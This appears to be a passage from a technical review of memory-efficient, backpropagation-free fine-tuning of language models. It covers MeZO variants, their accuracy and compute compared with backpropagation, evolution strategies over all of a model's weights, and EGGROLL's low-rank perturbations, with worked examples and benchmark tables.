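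On RTE, Sparse MeZO raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 71.7% to 80.7% and reached 70% in about 5,000 steps, compared with 17,500 for MeZO. A version that selected weights at random gained almost nothing, averaging 76.9% over six tasks against MeZO's 76.6%. The benefit therefore comes from choosing small weights, not from perturbing fewer of them. This is consistent with the fact that leaving out four fifths of the weights cuts the noise only fivefold. The gains were smaller on harder material. On AQuA, a set of five-option algebra word problems, Mistral-7B improved from 24.0% to 26.6%, where guessing would score 20%.

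*CurvZO* (Wang, Chen and Tang) uses curvature to choose which weights to perturb. Other variants, such as SubZero, restrict the perturbation to low-rank matrices.

### Several directions in one batch

*FZOO* scores N perturbed copies of the model on the same batch and uses the unperturbed loss as a baseline. If l_i is the loss of copy i, l₀ is the unperturbed loss and s is the standard deviation of the N perturbed losses, then

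ĝ = (1/(Nσ)) Σ (l_i − l₀) ε_i,  θ ← θ − α ĝ / s

Every entry of ε_i is +1 or −1 instead of a Gaussian number. A perturbed layer with weights W computes (W + σE)x = Wx + σEx, where E holds the layer's entries of ε_i. Because these are all +1 or −1, computing Ex takes only additions and subtractions. With N = 8, a step runs nine forward passes in about three times the time that MeZO takes for two.

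The estimate is still very noisy after averaging eight directions. By Malladi and colleagues' formula, its squared length on OPT-13B falls from about 13 billion to about 1.6 billion times that of the true gradient. Dividing by s probably matters more. *FZOO* shows that s² averages about σ² times the squared length of the true gradient, so dividing by s makes every step roughly the same length. The optimiser can then move quickly where the loss is flat without overshooting where it is steep, and it needs no stored averages. If AdaMeZO's v mainly measures overall steepness, the two methods work partly in the same way.

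On average, *FZOO* needed a third as many forward passes as MeZO. It did especially well when it trained directly on a score that isn't smooth. When OPT-13B was trained on SQuAD's F1 score, FZOO reached 84.7 and MeZO reached 78.5. MeZO needed the smooth loss to reach 84.7. On OPT-66B, the largest model, FZOO averaged 71.5% over four tasks, compared with 69.8% for MeZO, but its accuracy on WSC was lower, at 58.6% compared with 63.5%.

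### Comparing the variants

The scores below are averages in percent, and each row comes from the experiments of the people who proposed the method.

| Variant | Forward passes per step | Memory (MeZO = 1) | Model and test | MeZO | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaMeZO | 2 | 1.07 | LLaMA-7B, 11 tasks | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| HiZOO | 3 | 2.0 (HiZOO-L 1.1) | OPT-13B, 7 tasks | 70.2 | 72.1 |
| MeZO-SVRG | 4, plus the anchor passes | about 2 | OPT-2.7B, 3 tasks, no prompts | 55.0 | 61.3 |
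| Sparse MeZO | 2 | 1.0 | LLaMA-7B, 6 tasks | 76.6 | 80.3 |
| FZOO | 9 | 1.0 | Llama-3-8B, 11 tasks | 75.4 | 77.2 |

The rows can't be used to rank the variants, because the MeZO baselines differ by more than the variants improve on them. Cai and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tuned LLaMA-7B on 1,000 examples of RTE, and their untuned models scored within half a point of each other. After tuning with plain MeZO, the model scored 54.7% in one experiment and 71.7% in the other. Cai and colleagues ended a run once the loss had not improved for five checks in a row, which may have stopped MeZO early. Sparse MeZO and *FZOO* are still good first choices for a developer with a fixed memory budget, since neither needs more memory than MeZO.

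### Privacy noise on a single number

*DPZero* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies zeroth-order tuning to differentially private training. It adds noise only to the slope, since the direction ε doesn't depend on the data. The update is θ ← θ − α (ḡ + z) ε, where ḡ is the average of the examples' slopes, each limited to a fixed range, and z is one random number. The obvious method instead treats each example's estimate as an ordinary gradient, limits its length and adds random noise to all d entries. The possible length of the estimate grows with d, so the noise on each entry must grow too. For a model with 7 billion weights and the same limit on the slopes, the noise in DPZero's final update is about 84,000 times shorter than with the obvious method, a factor of √d. Zhang and colleagues prove an error bound that grows only with the logarithm of d when the loss has significant curvature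 in few directions. Limiting each example's influence also takes little compute, since it requires only one loss per example instead of a whole gradient from backpropagation. DP-ZO is the same algorithm apart from a small difference in how it draws ε.

MeZO's reliance on a single slope also helps in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The devices can exchange slopes instead of gradients with billions of entries. *Converge Faster, Talk Less* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adds curvature scaling to this scheme without requiring the devices to send more data.

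## Where zeroth-order tuning falls short of backpropagation

Papers that introduce MeZO variants mostly compare them with MeZO, but someone choosing a method also needs a comparison with backpropagation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early broad comparison across five families of models in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning*. They ran backpropagation for 625 steps and the zeroth-order methods for 20,000. On COPA, a cause-and-effect task, the two approaches scored about the same. With LoRA, MeZO reached 87% on OPT-13B and backpropagation 88%, and both reached 90% on Mistral-7B. But on WinoGrande, where the model uses everyday knowledge to decide which of two nouns fills a blank, backpropagation with Adam beat MeZO on all four models by between 4 and 8 points. On Mistral-7B, backpropagation scored 76.9% and MeZO 68.7%, while guessing would score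 50%.

### The gap by type of task

In *Dominant-Layer ZO*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on LLaMA2-7B and on Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from 2025. Each method tuned all the weights on up to 1,000 examples per task. Backpropagation used AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and made five passes through the data at 8 examples per step, or 625 steps for 1,000 examples. MeZO took 10,000 steps of 16 examples each. Yu and colleagues tuned the step size for both methods. Scores are accuracy in percent, except on SQuAD and DROP, where they are F1.

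| Task | LLaMA2-7B untuned | MeZO | AdamW | Qwen3-8B untuned | MeZO | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 58.0 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 58.0 | 92.1 | 95.4 |
| RTE (does one text imply another) | 61.7 | 65.3 | 84.8 | 87.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 |
| CB (does a speaker accept a claim) | 32.1 | 71.4 | 85.7 | 82.1 | 92.9 | 94.6 |
| BoolQ (yes or no from a passage) | 66.7 | 76.7 | 86.7 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 89.9 |
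| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 36.5 | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 78.9 |
| MultiRC (check answers against a passage) | 45.3 | 64.4 | 82.6 | 76.4 | 87.2 | 90.1 |
| COPA (multiple choice) | 81.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| SQuAD (short written answers) | 60.4 | 87.3 | 90.7 | 83.0 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| DROP (written answers with arithmetic) | 19.7 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 63.6 | 64.1 | 71.6 |
| Average | 51.3 | 71.9 | 81.4 | 75.6 | 84.5 | 88.4 |

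MeZO's average is 9.5 points below backpropagation's on LLaMA2-7B and 3.8 points below it on Qwen3-8B. The difference is smaller on Qwen3-8B mainly because the untuned model already does well and has less to gain. On both models, MeZO achieved about 70% of backpropagation's gain.

The share of backpropagation's gain that MeZO achieves varies widely between tasks. MeZO got about nine tenths of the gain on SST-2 and all of it on COPA. On LLaMA2-7B, it got only a sixth of the gain on RTE and half on MultiRC. On Qwen3-8B, backpropagation raised the DROP score by 8.1 points and the WSC score by 8.7, while MeZO raised them by 0.6 and 0. Small differences in the table mean little, since most of the runs used a single random seed and some test sets are tiny. For example, CB has 56 test questions, so the 1.8-point gap on Qwen3-8B is a difference of one answer.

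Backpropagation also came out ahead in other recent comparisons, though not on every task. *AGZO* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,000 steps of backpropagation with 20,000 of MeZO on Pangu-1B, a small Huawei model. Backpropagation scored 5 to 9 points higher on five of the six tasks. *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) reports that its own zeroth-order method nearly matched backpropagation on SST-2 and COPA when tuning OPT-1.3B, but trailed it on other tasks.

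Some papers report much better results for MeZO, and a weak baseline can explain them. In *Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization*, Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that MeZO beat backpropagation by 91.1% to 62.5% on CB, using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. To save compute, they ran backpropagation with plain gradient descent and one initial step size. On LLaMA2-7B, their backpropagation runs scored 63.2% on RTE and 60.7% on CB. Yu and colleagues, using AdamW with a tuned step size, got 84.8% and 85.7% on the same model and tasks. The better baseline adds more than 20 points on both tasks, which can turn an apparent MeZO win into a clear loss.

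There is much less evidence on long answers, mathematics and code. SQuAD and DROP require written answers, but these are usually only a few words long. Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2026), in *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, tuned models to write one-sentence news summaries. Zeroth-order tuning of a LoRA correction raised Qwen3-8B's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, from 18.6 to 27.0. The main results don't include a backpropagation score, so they show that the method learns the task but not how far it falls short of backpropagation.

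The sharpest comparison on mathematics comes from training on rewards, which is a different problem from supervised tuning. In *Trust the Direction, Search the Step*, McGee, Bergou and Dutta (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. It scored 78.2% with AdamW and 0.0% with MeZO. A score of zero suggests that MeZO's training broke the model, perhaps because its steps were too large, so the result is weak evidence of how a well-tuned supervised run would do. In Liu and colleagues' supervised test on algebra, MeZO also did little better than guessing.

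### What a matching run costs

MeZO does match backpropagation on COPA with OPT-13B, but it took 20,000 steps where backpropagation took 625. Zhang and colleagues also timed single steps on this model, using MultiRC passages of about 400 tokens and 4 examples per step. Combining those times with the step counts gives a rough estimate of how long MeZO takes to match backpropagation.

| | MeZO | Backpropagation, plain gradient descent | Backpropagation, Adam |
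|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20,000 | 625 | 625 |
| Forward passes | 40,000 | 625 | 625 |
| Backward passes | 0 | 625 | 625 |
| Seconds per step | 11.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Total hours | 61.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Graphics cards | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPU-hours | 62 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| Peak memory | 64 GB | 148 GB | 245 GB |

MeZO takes 18 times as long as backpropagation with Adam and uses 4.6 times as many GPU-hours. COPA's texts are shorter than MultiRC's, so an actual COPA run would be faster with both methods. On MultiRC, MeZO doesn't match backpropagation even with the extra time and GPU-hours, and it finished 11 points behind in the OPT-13B runs of Malladi and colleagues.

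MeZO used fewer GPU-hours than backpropagation on OPT-30B, where backpropagation needed eight GPUs and a MeZO step ran more than 7 times faster. The table shows the opposite result on OPT-13B, because a MeZO step is only 1.7 times faster and MeZO takes 32 times as many steps. MeZO saves GPU-hours only when backpropagation has to run very inefficiently.

The timing table also favours MeZO because it uses 4 examples per step for both methods, whereas MeZO usually uses 16 and backpropagation 8. With 16 examples per step, MeZO runs single examples through the model 640,000 times over 20,000 steps. Backpropagation processes 5,000 examples, which is equivalent to 15,000 forward passes if a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. MeZO therefore needs about 43 times as much computation. Shang and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations for SST-2 on three models and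 got a ratio of about 46 each time.

Runs in newer work still take hours. At the step times Yu and colleagues report, 10,000 MeZO steps on LLaMA2-7B would take 3.2 hours on SST-2 and 18 hours on DROP, whose passages are much longer. On SST-2, generating the noise and updating the weights took 61% of the time. Restricting both to one well-chosen layer cut the run to 1.3 hours, but it saved only about a tenth of the time on DROP, where forward passes take nearly all of it. *GRZO* (2026), which proposes another zeroth-order method, reports 4 to 8 hours per task for models of 8 and 13 billion weights on a server with eight graphics cards.

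Using even more forward passes per step helps little on hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues tuned OPT-1.3B on WinoGrande and got 55.5% accuracy with one random direction per step and 55.7% when they averaged 26 directions. Perturbing the model's 26 blocks of weights separately, which takes the same number of forward passes as averaging 26 directions, gave 57.2%.

### Why the gap widens with difficulty

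Consider a batch of 16 examples whose answers each have 300 tokens. The model makes 4,800 predictions, and backpropagation sends an error signal from each one back through all the layers. Lin and colleagues write the gradient of a layer's weight matrix as

∇L(W) = Q Hᵀ

where each column of H is the layer's input at one token and the matching column of Q is the error signal at that token. The product is a sum with one term per token.

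MeZO reduces the same 4,800 predictions to one slope along its random direction. Suppose a perturbation makes the model better at arithmetic and worse at finding the right sentence in the passage, by equal amounts. The two changes cancel and the weights don't move. Backpropagation would have computed a separate correction for each.

Lin and colleagues also calculate the average cosine similarity between a MeZO step and the true gradient. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For D weights, the average is about √(2/(πD)), which is 0.0002 for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. Each step therefore makes very little progress, and the optimiser relies on the random parts of many steps averaging out.

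Zeroth-order tuning can work for sentiment classification because the prompted model already leans towards the right word, and a random direction that helps on one review will often help on others. A task such as DROP requires the model to find several facts, combine them and write the result, so there are more separate things to improve and a single random direction is less likely to improve them all.

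Answer length can't be the whole explanation. On LLaMA2-7B, MeZO trails backpropagation by 3.4 points on SQuAD, which has written answers, but by 19.5 on RTE, where the answer is one word. A better explanation is that MeZO readily teaches a model what kind of answer to give but struggles to teach it a new skill. Untuned LLaMA2-7B already gets many SQuAD answers partly right, so much of the gain from tuning probably comes from answering in the expected form. RTE's format is just as simple, but the model has to get better at judging whether one text implies another.

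Yu and colleagues' experiments on single layers also suggest why zeroth-order tuning does worse on harder tasks. They tuned each of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers with the others frozen. With backpropagation, tuning any layer they tried raised the DROP score from 19.7 to at least 33.9. With MeZO, tuning the second layer raised it to 41.1, slightly better than tuning the whole model, but tuning any one of thirteen later layers left it within a point of the untuned score. Their explanation is that a change to the second layer has a large effect on the loss because it passes through all the later layers. MeZO can only learn from changes that move the final loss noticeably, whereas backpropagation gives every layer a usable gradient. If a hard task needs changes in many layers, MeZO will miss most of them.

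Adam also sets a separate step size for each weight, which helps backpropagation much more than zeroth-order methods, because their gradient estimates hide the differences between weights. In LoRA experiments by Dbouk and colleagues, a zeroth-order version of Adam did no better than plain zeroth-order descent with a well-chosen step size. With Qwen3-8B on SQuAD, for example, the two scored 83.2 and 82.7.

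### Equal memory and equal time

Equal time clearly favours backpropagation. In the 3.4 hours that 625 Adam steps take on OPT-13B, MeZO completes about 1,100 of its 20,000 steps.

Zeroth-order tuning has a smaller memory advantage when backpropagation uses a setup that needs less memory than full tuning with Adam. On OPT-6.7B with one text per batch, Shang and colleagues measured 26.8 GB for plain gradient descent and 14.8 GB for MeZO. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) calculates that gradient checkpointing cuts MeZO's advantage to about fivefold on long texts, and that the ratio falls to 2 for very wide models. The paper concludes that MeZO can tune a model at least twice as large in the same memory.

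A developer can use that saving to tune the same model more cheaply or to tune a larger one. For the same model, QLoRA is a strong alternative that uses backpropagation. It trains a LoRA correction on top of a frozen model stored in 4 bits per weight. LLaMA2-7B takes 3.4 GB at 4 bits, while MeZO on the 16-bit model takes 14.8 GB, which leaves QLoRA about 11 GB for the correction, its optimiser and the activations. With checkpointing, a batch of 8 texts of 512 tokens needs about 1 GB for layer outputs, plus the activations of whichever layer the program is recomputing. Backpropagation should therefore fit comfortably in the memory that MeZO uses. Zhang and colleagues' LoRA results, with parity on COPA and a loss of 4 to 8 points on WinoGrande, suggest how much quality a developer would lose by choosing MeZO.

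Zeroth-order methods can also use 4-bit models, which restores some of their advantage. *QuZO* (2025) reports 5.47 times less peak memory than QLoRA on a 4-bit OPT-1.3B. That model's weights take only 0.65 GB, so activations probably account for most of QLoRA's memory there, and the ratio would shrink with checkpointing or a larger model. *QuZO* also reports beating backpropagation on a 13-billion-weight model, but the comparison is with low-precision backpropagation. QLoRA avoids this limitation by keeping its small trained correction in higher precision.

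Results from Lin and colleagues allow a rough test of the other choice, tuning a larger model. They tuned Qwen3-0.6B with backpropagation, and Qwen3-4B with MeZO because backpropagation ran out of memory on their two 24 GB cards. The two setups need similar amounts of memory. Adam uses 12 bytes per weight, so the small model would need about 7 GB, not counting activations. MeZO uses 2 bytes per weight, so the large model needs about 8 GB.

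| Task | Qwen3-0.6B, backpropagation | Qwen3-4B, MeZO | Qwen3-4B, in-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| CB | 94.6 | 85.7 | 82.1 |
| BoolQ | 76.8 | 82.3 | 82.7 |
| MultiRC | 82.6 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| RTE | 80.8 | 83.7 | 83.5 |
| WiC (does a word keep its meaning) | 67.5 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| SQuAD | 87.1 | 87.0 | 55.5 |
| Average | 82.8 | 82.5 | 77.0 |

The small model tuned with backpropagation does as well on average as a model almost seven times its size tuned with MeZO. If both runs used the same batch size, the MeZO run also took about 90 times the computation. The larger model costs more to run afterwards, too. It does better on the three tasks that involve reading a passage or judging what a text implies, where its greater general ability probably helps. A developer who also needs that ability for other work has a reason to prefer the larger model.

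In-context learning takes the least compute, since it needs no training. On Qwen3-4B it beat MeZO on SST-2 and BoolQ and came within 0.2 points of it on MultiRC and RTE. After 20,000 steps, MeZO was clearly better on CB, WiC and especially SQuAD, where in-context learning did worse than the untuned model without examples.

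## Evolution strategies over all the weights of a language model

MeZO works best when both perturbed models read the same fixed text and the loss changes smoothly with the weights. Many tasks meet neither condition. To solve a number puzzle, for example, a model may write several hundred tokens, and a program then marks the answer right or wrong. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, September 2025, revised February 2026) used an evolution strategy on problems like this, changing every weight in models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The main test was Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3 it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

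### One update with 30 perturbed models

```
repeat:
    draw N = 30 random seeds
    for each seed i, on any free GPU:
        for each layer:  W ← W + σ · noise(seed i)
        R_i ← mean reward of this model's answers
        for each layer:  W ← W − σ · noise(seed i)

    z_i ← (R_i − mean of all R) / (standard deviation of all R)

    for each seed i, for each layer:
        W ← W + (α/N) · z_i · noise(seed i)
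```

For Countdown, Qiu and colleagues set σ to 0.001 and α to 0.0005 on every model they tried. Each perturbed model answers 200 training problems and is scored by its mean reward. An update uses 30 perturbed models, so it takes 6,000 answers and reduces them to 30 scores. A full run of 500 updates takes 3 million answers.

The perturbed models use greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. The same weights then always give the same answers, so any difference between two scores comes from the weights, not from random sampling. Greedy decoding isn't essential, though. Ba and colleagues used it for school mathematics but sampled answers when training on harder problems.

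Unlike the one-point estimate with the factor 1/(Nσ), the rule replaces each raw score with a z-score, the number of standard deviations the score is above or below the average. It also drops the division by σ, which only rescales the step, so its effect can be included in α.

Z-scoring fixes the length of the step regardless of the rewards, because the squares of the z-scores always add up to N. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate that length as α√(d/N). With Qiu and colleagues' settings, a typical weight moves by about 0.00009 per update and about 0.001 per perturbation, so each update is about 11 times shorter than a perturbation. The exception is when all the models receive the same reward, which makes the standard deviation zero. Ba and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator so that a tie leaves the weights unchanged.

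### An update worked by hand

Suppose a population has only four models, A to D, and each answers the same 200 puzzles, earning a reward of 1 per correct answer. Their mean reward is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.0374. With α = 0.0005, α/N is 0.000125. The last two columns show the update for a single weight.

| Model | Right answers | Reward | z-score | Multiplier on its perturbation (αz/N) | Random number for this weight | Change to this weight |
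|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 0.28 | −0.53 | −0.000067 | 0.4 | −0.000027 |
| B | 72 | 0.36 | +1.60 | +0.000200 | −1.1 | −0.000220 |
| C | 60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| D | 52 | 0.26 | −1.07 | −0.000134 | 0.9 | −0.000120 |
| Total | | | | | | −0.000367 |

The update moves the model towards B, away from D and, more weakly, away from A. C scored exactly the average, so it has no influence. The weight in the last columns falls because the best model had a lower value there and the two worst had higher ones.

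The calculation doesn't use the unperturbed model's score. Even if that model had solved 80 puzzles, more than any of the four perturbed models, the update would be the same.

A simpler rule would use only B's perturbation, since B scored best. Dailey and colleagues tried this with 30 models, shortening the best perturbation to the length of a normal step. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average of all 30 perturbations.

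### Seeds instead of stored noise

Storing thirty perturbations of a 7-billion-weight model would take 420 GB at 2 bytes per number. Qiu and colleagues store 30 seeds instead and change the weights in place, as MeZO does, so each GPU holds only one layer's noise in addition to the model. They also apply the final update one seed and one layer at a time, so the program never holds a complete update in memory.

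Adding the update in 30 pieces, one per seed, can lose precision. One seed typically contributes about 0.000017 to a weight, less than a third of the gap between neighbouring 16-bit values near 0.1, so most of these additions would round back to the old value. A program can avoid this by summing a layer's 30 contributions before adding them to the weights.

Qiu and colleagues' program also restarts the random generator with the same seed at each layer, so the noise in different layers is partly correlated. In preliminary experiments, they found no significant difference from fully independent noise. Ba and colleagues avoid the correlation by combining the seed with the name of each block of weights.

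The perturbed models don't depend on each other, so up to 30 GPUs can each test one at the same time. In Qiu and colleagues' published algorithm, one main process applies the update and sends the new weights to every other process. Ba and colleagues avoid sending weights by having each of eight GPUs regenerate all the noise and update its own copy of the model. The GPUs need to exchange only seeds and scores, a few hundred bytes per update, compared with 14 GB for the weights of a 7-billion-weight model. However, the program generates each perturbation ten times per update across the eight GPUs, instead of three.

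Salimans and colleagues introduced this way of sharing the work. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 11 hours on one 18-core machine and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

### What changed since 2017

Salimans and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, such as robot controllers with two hidden layers of 64 units. According to Qiu and colleagues, that work and its successors used populations of 10,000 or more for networks of at most a few million weights. Their own experiments used 30 models for networks a thousand times larger. The reasons that so few can be enough involve both the noise in the update and the structure of pretrained models. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), from the same group, presents the small population as overturning the long-held assumption that ES needs populations in the thousands.

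The newer algorithm is also simpler. Qiu and colleagues deliberately left out several techniques to show that the basic method works without them:

- **Rank transformation** would give B and D in the example above weights of equal size, although B is further from the average. Salimans and colleagues used it to stop a few extreme scores from dominating the update.
- **Mirrored sampling** probably helps little here, since the models write their own answers. Ba and colleagues trained on GSM8K with and without mirrored pairs, using the same number of perturbed models, and the pairs improved neither the training reward nor the results on new problems.
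- **Weight decay** shrinks the weights slightly at each step, so that they don't grow large compared with the noise.
- **Virtual batch normalisation** rescales a network's internal values using a fixed set of reference inputs. Salimans and colleagues needed it to make randomly perturbed Atari players behave differently enough from each other.
- **Adam** gives way to plain steps.

Others had already tuned language models with evolutionary methods, mostly over far fewer weights. According to Qiu and colleagues, Toledano-López and colleagues tuned the 325 weights in a model's last layer in 2022, and Jin and colleagues tuned up to 1,600 numbers in a low-rank correction in 2024. Also in 2024, Sanchez Carmona and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and selects models, on about 9.5 million weights and got worse results than with Adam.

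Qiu and colleagues describe their work as the first successful use of ES to tune all the weights of models with billions of weights. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as ES. MeZO, which is in effect a mirrored evolution strategy with a population of two, had already tuned all the weights of a 66-billion-weight model, though mainly with a smooth loss and short answers. The new result was that a plain one-point strategy with a population of a few dozen models could improve long written answers using only a reward for each whole answer.

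### Z-scores against raw rewards

Without z-scoring, the four perturbations in the example would get weights of 0.28, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.26. On average, about 98% of the step's squared length would come from their mean of 0.30. A baseline solves the same problem for the one-point estimate.

Ba and colleagues compared the two versions in matched one-point runs, and the mean reward was higher with z-scores at every stage after the start of training. The comparison covered only one setting and measured training reward, not performance on new problems. It also doesn't separate the effects of the two parts of z-scoring, so subtracting the mean alone might have worked as well.

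Dividing by the standard deviation may hurt training when there are very few models. With two models whose scores differ, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, so a lead of one question moves the model as far as a lead of fifty. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested N = 2 with right-or-wrong rewards on models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. With normalisation, training collapsed or made the models worse. Without it, the models improved on GSM8K and on TREC, the question-sorting task. Cho and Han argue that some failures blamed on small populations come from the reward design and the normalisation, but they don't conclude that two models are always enough.

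### Choosing the noise scale

Since z-scoring fixes the length of the step, σ affects only its direction in this algorithm. Ba and colleagues write that if σ is too small, the search covers only a narrow region around the current model, and training may overfit the observed rewards and get stuck. They also write that if σ is too large, training becomes unstable and performance can collapse. They don't give measurements for either case.

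Dailey and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory as Qiu, measured the effect of σ by varying it alone while training Qwen2.5-7B on 4 by 4 Sudoku puzzles. A value of 0.001 gave much better results than 0.0001 or 0.00025, and a wider sweep showed that results also got worse when σ was too large.

They explain the failure at small σ differently from Ba and colleagues. When they moved the model gradually along one random direction, its accuracy jittered over distances much shorter than a normal perturbation. Greedy decoding can't prevent this, because a tiny change in the weights can still flip an early token. Very close to the current model, score differences are mostly jitter. Further away, the underlying slope produces larger differences while the jitter stays the same size. At even greater distances, the scores mainly reflect how sharply the reward curves downward in each direction,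 which hides the slope again.

Dailey and colleagues put this trade-off in a formula. If g is the gradient of the reward, s the size of the jitter and Q the matrix of curvatures, the expected progress along the gradient in one update is

α‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + s²/σ² + σ² tr(Q²)/2)

where tr(Q²) is the sum of the squared curvatures. Raising σ shrinks the jitter term and enlarges the curvature term, and progress is greatest at σ = (2s²/tr(Q²))^(1/4). The fourth root means that the best σ changes slowly. If the jitter on different problems is independent, using 16 times as many problems cuts s to a quarter but only halves the best σ. The formula can't yet set σ in advance, because nobody has a reliable way to measure the jitter and the curvature during a run.

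A σ that trains well can produce perturbed models that are all worse than the current one. Dailey and colleagues saw this on Sudoku and Countdown with σ at 0.001. Early in training, many perturbed models beat the current model. Later almost none did, yet the current model kept improving. Salimans and colleagues had considered it crucial that perturbations occasionally produce a better model, but these runs show that ES can work without this, because the update uses only the differences between the perturbed models' scores. To check whether those differences were still informative, Dailey and colleagues scored 300 directions at several noise scales. In most cases, directions that scored relatively well at a large σ also tended to do so at a small one.

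The effect was strongest when every model answered all 800 training problems, and weaker with smaller batches. Because of this effect, counting the models that beat the current one is an unreliable way to choose σ. The two smaller values of σ produced more such models, but training with them made much less progress.

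## Low-rank and subspace perturbations

In Qiu and colleagues' program, each GPU holds one perturbed model at a time and runs it on 200 problems, which suits a population of 30. In a population of thousands, where each model answers only a few problems, every model would need its own version of every weight matrix, and the GPU would spend nearly all its time reading matrices from memory. EGGROLL avoids this by using perturbations that need little memory and computation, while still letting the update change the weights in any direction. SubZero, ES on LoRA corrections and ESSA instead restrict the search to a smaller space.

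### Why many different matrices slow a GPU down

A GPU does arithmetic much faster than it reads memory. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU can do about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but can move only 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from memory. It therefore has to do about 300 operations for each byte it moves to keep its arithmetic units busy.

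Consider a layer with an m by m weight matrix and a batch of B inputs. In ordinary inference, the GPU reads the matrix once and multiplies all the inputs by it, which gives

Bm / (2B + m)

operations per byte. For m = 8,192, a batch of 324 reaches 300. If each input has its own perturbed matrix, the GPU has to read B matrices, and the figure becomes m/(m + 2). That is below 1 for any batch size, so more than 99% of the GPU's arithmetic capacity sits idle.

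Reusing each perturbed matrix for many inputs, as Qiu and colleagues do, largely removes the memory bottleneck. With 200 answers generated at once on a layer 4,096 wide, the GPU would do about 180 operations per byte moved, or 60% of what it needs to run at full speed. Ordinary ES is extremely slow only when the population is large and each member processes few inputs.

### EGGROLL's algorithm

Sarkar and colleagues published EGGROLL (Evolution Guided General Optimisation via Low-rank Learning) in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. It builds the perturbation of an m by n weight matrix W from two thin random matrices with r columns each, A with m rows and B with n rows:

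E = ABᵀ / √r

Dividing by √r keeps the variance of every entry at 1, whatever the rank r. If u is the layer's input, written as a row of numbers, the perturbed layer computes

u(W + σE)ᵀ = uWᵀ + (σ/√r)(uB)Aᵀ

The first term uses the same W for every member of the population, so the GPU reads W once for the whole batch. The second term differs between members, but it can be computed without building E. With r = 1, A = (1, −2), B = (0.5, 3) and u = (2, 1), uB is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 4, and multiplying A by 4 gives (4, −8). Building the full matrix E, with rows (0.5, 3) and (−1, −6), and multiplying u by it gives the same answer with more work.

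The memory saving grows with the width of the layer. A full perturbation of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 1, A and B have 4,096 numbers each, or 8,192 in total, 2,048 times fewer. For a population of 1,000, the noise for this one layer takes 34 GB with full perturbations and 16 MB with rank-1 ones.

```
repeat:
    for each member i, all in one batch:
        draw A_i and B_i from seed i
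        run the model; each layer computes uWᵀ + (σ/√r)(uB_i)A_iᵀ
        f_i ← score of this member's answers
    share the scores between GPUs
    for each W:
        W ← W + (α/N) Σ f_i A_i B_iᵀ / √r
```

At rank 1, the sum in the last line is also a single matrix multiplication, so the program never builds the individual perturbations there either.

When each member answers several questions, Sarkar and colleagues subtract the population's average score on each question, divide by one standard deviation computed over all the scores, and average the results for each member. Subtracting the question's average stops an easy question from raising every member's score. Using a single standard deviation avoids the bias that GRPO gets from dividing by a separate one for each question.

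### Why the update is not low-rank

All rows of a rank-1 perturbation are multiples of one row. In the example above, the second row of E is −2 times the first. Adding a second perturbation with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1) gives a matrix with rows (1.5, 2) and (0, −7), which no longer has this property. The weighted sum of N perturbations of rank r has rank up to N·r, or the smaller side of the weight matrix if that is less. A single update to a 4,096-wide layer can therefore reach full rank with 4,096 rank-1 perturbations. Mirrored pairs halve the N·r limit, since ε and −ε contribute multiples of the same matrix to the sum.

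Updates from a small population can also add up to a full-rank change over a whole run. With 30 different directions per update, 500 updates sum 15,000 rank-1 matrices, more than the 4,096 needed for full rank in a 4,096-wide layer.

### The 91% figure

Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL runs at up to 91% of the speed of pure batch inference. They timed one linear layer, 8,192 wide, in a 16-bit format on a single GPU equivalent to an H100, with batches of up to 1,024. They generated the noise before timing started. Generating it during the run is slower, but low-rank noise takes little memory to store in advance.

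The timing therefore covers a single matrix multiplication, not a whole language model generating answers. Sarkar and colleagues also describe EGGROLL as a hundred times faster than ordinary ES at large populations, but their baseline gives every input its own full matrix, so EGGROLL wouldn't necessarily run Qiu and colleagues' experiments a hundred times faster.

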